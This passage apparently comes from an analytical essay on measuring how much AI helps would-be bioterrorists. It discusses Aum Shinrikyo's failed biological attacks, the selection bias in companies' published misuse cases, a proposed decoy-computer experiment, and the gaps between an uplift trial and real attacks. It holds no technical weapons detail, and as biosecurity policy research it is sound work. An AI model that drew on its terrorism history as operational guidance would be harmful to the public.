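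### Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks

The best-documented biological weapons program outside a government predates chatbots. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes this effort, drawing mainly on a study whose researchers interviewed key members, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that study.

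Aum had time, people and money. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. About a dozen senior members took part in its crimes, helped by followers who often did not know what they were working on. The head of the biological program had studied virology at the doctoral level but had little practical experience with bacteria.

Fear of detection made the cult's work harder. The cult apparently avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections because police might trace the order, and Bleek thinks it probably never obtained a dangerous strain. After police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its biological and chemical weapons facilities.

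Aum persisted after failures but learned little from them. When it tested its first biological product on mice, they showed no ill effects. It sprayed large amounts around Tokyo anyway, and nobody seems to have fallen ill. It restarted its biological weapons program in 1992 with a different agent, failed again, and went back to the first one. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

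A chatbot might have told the cult that its tests on mice showed the product did not work. But members had already ignored those results, so they might have ignored the chatbot too. A volunteer in a trial has less reason to go ahead after a failed test, because no leader is demanding an attack.

### Who is missing from the records

A company's records include only the misusers it caught, and the company then chooses which cases to publish. These two filters can skew the evidence in opposite directions. Suppose 80 of 100 misusers are careless and 20 are careful, and a company catches half of the careless ones but only a tenth of the careful ones. Then 40 of the 42 people it catches, or about 95%, are careless. If it publishes the six most striking cases, including both careful people, a third of the published cases involve careful misusers. That is more than their true share of 20%.

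Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably left out people who tried one or two questions and stopped. They found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

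Companies may also have commercial reasons for what they publish. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*, notes that Anthropic released its September findings while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may want to look vigilant and may prefer not to describe misuse it caught too late. Security agencies also often do not reveal how attackers used AI, according to Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*.

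People who fail quietly are even easier to miss. Neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's biological attacks, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If the cult had stopped before using sarin, investigators might never have discovered its biological program. Known plots also fail often. The research network GNET cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

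Decoy computers on the open internet could fill part of this gap for hacking, because they record intruders whom no AI company has noticed. Researchers could show a random half of the intruders a warning that the system is monitored, then compare how long each half stays. This would measure fear of detection in people who face real consequences if caught, which the experiment with professional security testers could not. But many visitors are automated programs, and a person who leaves early may have been frightened, bored or suspicious of the decoy. Biology has no close equivalent, since a fake supplier of dangerous material would be a police operation rather than an experiment.

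### Trial conditions compared with real ones

This table compares the Cambridge trial with the real cases. The last column shows how each difference is likely to affect an estimate of misusers' chance of success with AI:

| Condition | In the trial | In real cases | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Eight weeks | Often months or years | Understates |
| Choice of target | Set by the researchers | Up to the misuser, who can switch | Unknown |
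| Fear of detection | None | Can restrict purchases and interrupt work | Overstates |
| Outside help | No messages or forum posts | Suppliers, resellers and allies | Understates |
| Money | Wage and equipped laboratory | From very little to millions of dollars | Overstates for poor misusers, unknown for rich ones |
| Teamwork | Individual results | Sometimes a division of labor | Understates for groups |
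| Response to failure | Paid to keep trying | Some persist, and others leave no record | Unknown |

A misuser has no official deadline, but fear of detection can create one, as arrests allegedly did for the Red Fort bomber. Someone who thinks the police are close may attack before he is ready or abandon the plan, so extra time is less useful to him.

Volunteers in a trial have to keep working on the assigned task, but a real misuser might drop it for something easier. The trial could then overstate the risk of a biological attack and miss the harm he does by other means, such as the sarin Aum used.

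Outside help and teamwork matter most when they supply a skill that the misuser lacks. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that lone actors mainly gain information from AI and still struggle with practical work, whereas groups can pool skills and equipment. They want researchers to report uplift separately for different kinds of user. Each person added to a group also gives police someone else to arrest or question.

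Aum Shinrikyo's experience suggests that a group can have enough money for equipment and still lack the competence to use it well. A rich group might build a bad laboratory, or it could hire scientists who are better than any trial volunteer.

Response to failure is the hardest condition to judge because the records contain little about people who quit after their first setback. The Yemeni group and the Tumbler Ridge attacker both came back after one. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring recovery from failure separately from skills such as planning. Aum's repeated attempts show that people can persist without recovering from failure.

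A trial of people working alone can understate the danger from people who work with a skilled partner, while overstating how much AI adds to it. Suppose that 5% of people working alone succeed without AI and 15% succeed with it, an uplift ratio of 3. With a skilled partner, 20% succeed without AI and 25% succeed with it, an uplift ratio of 1.25.
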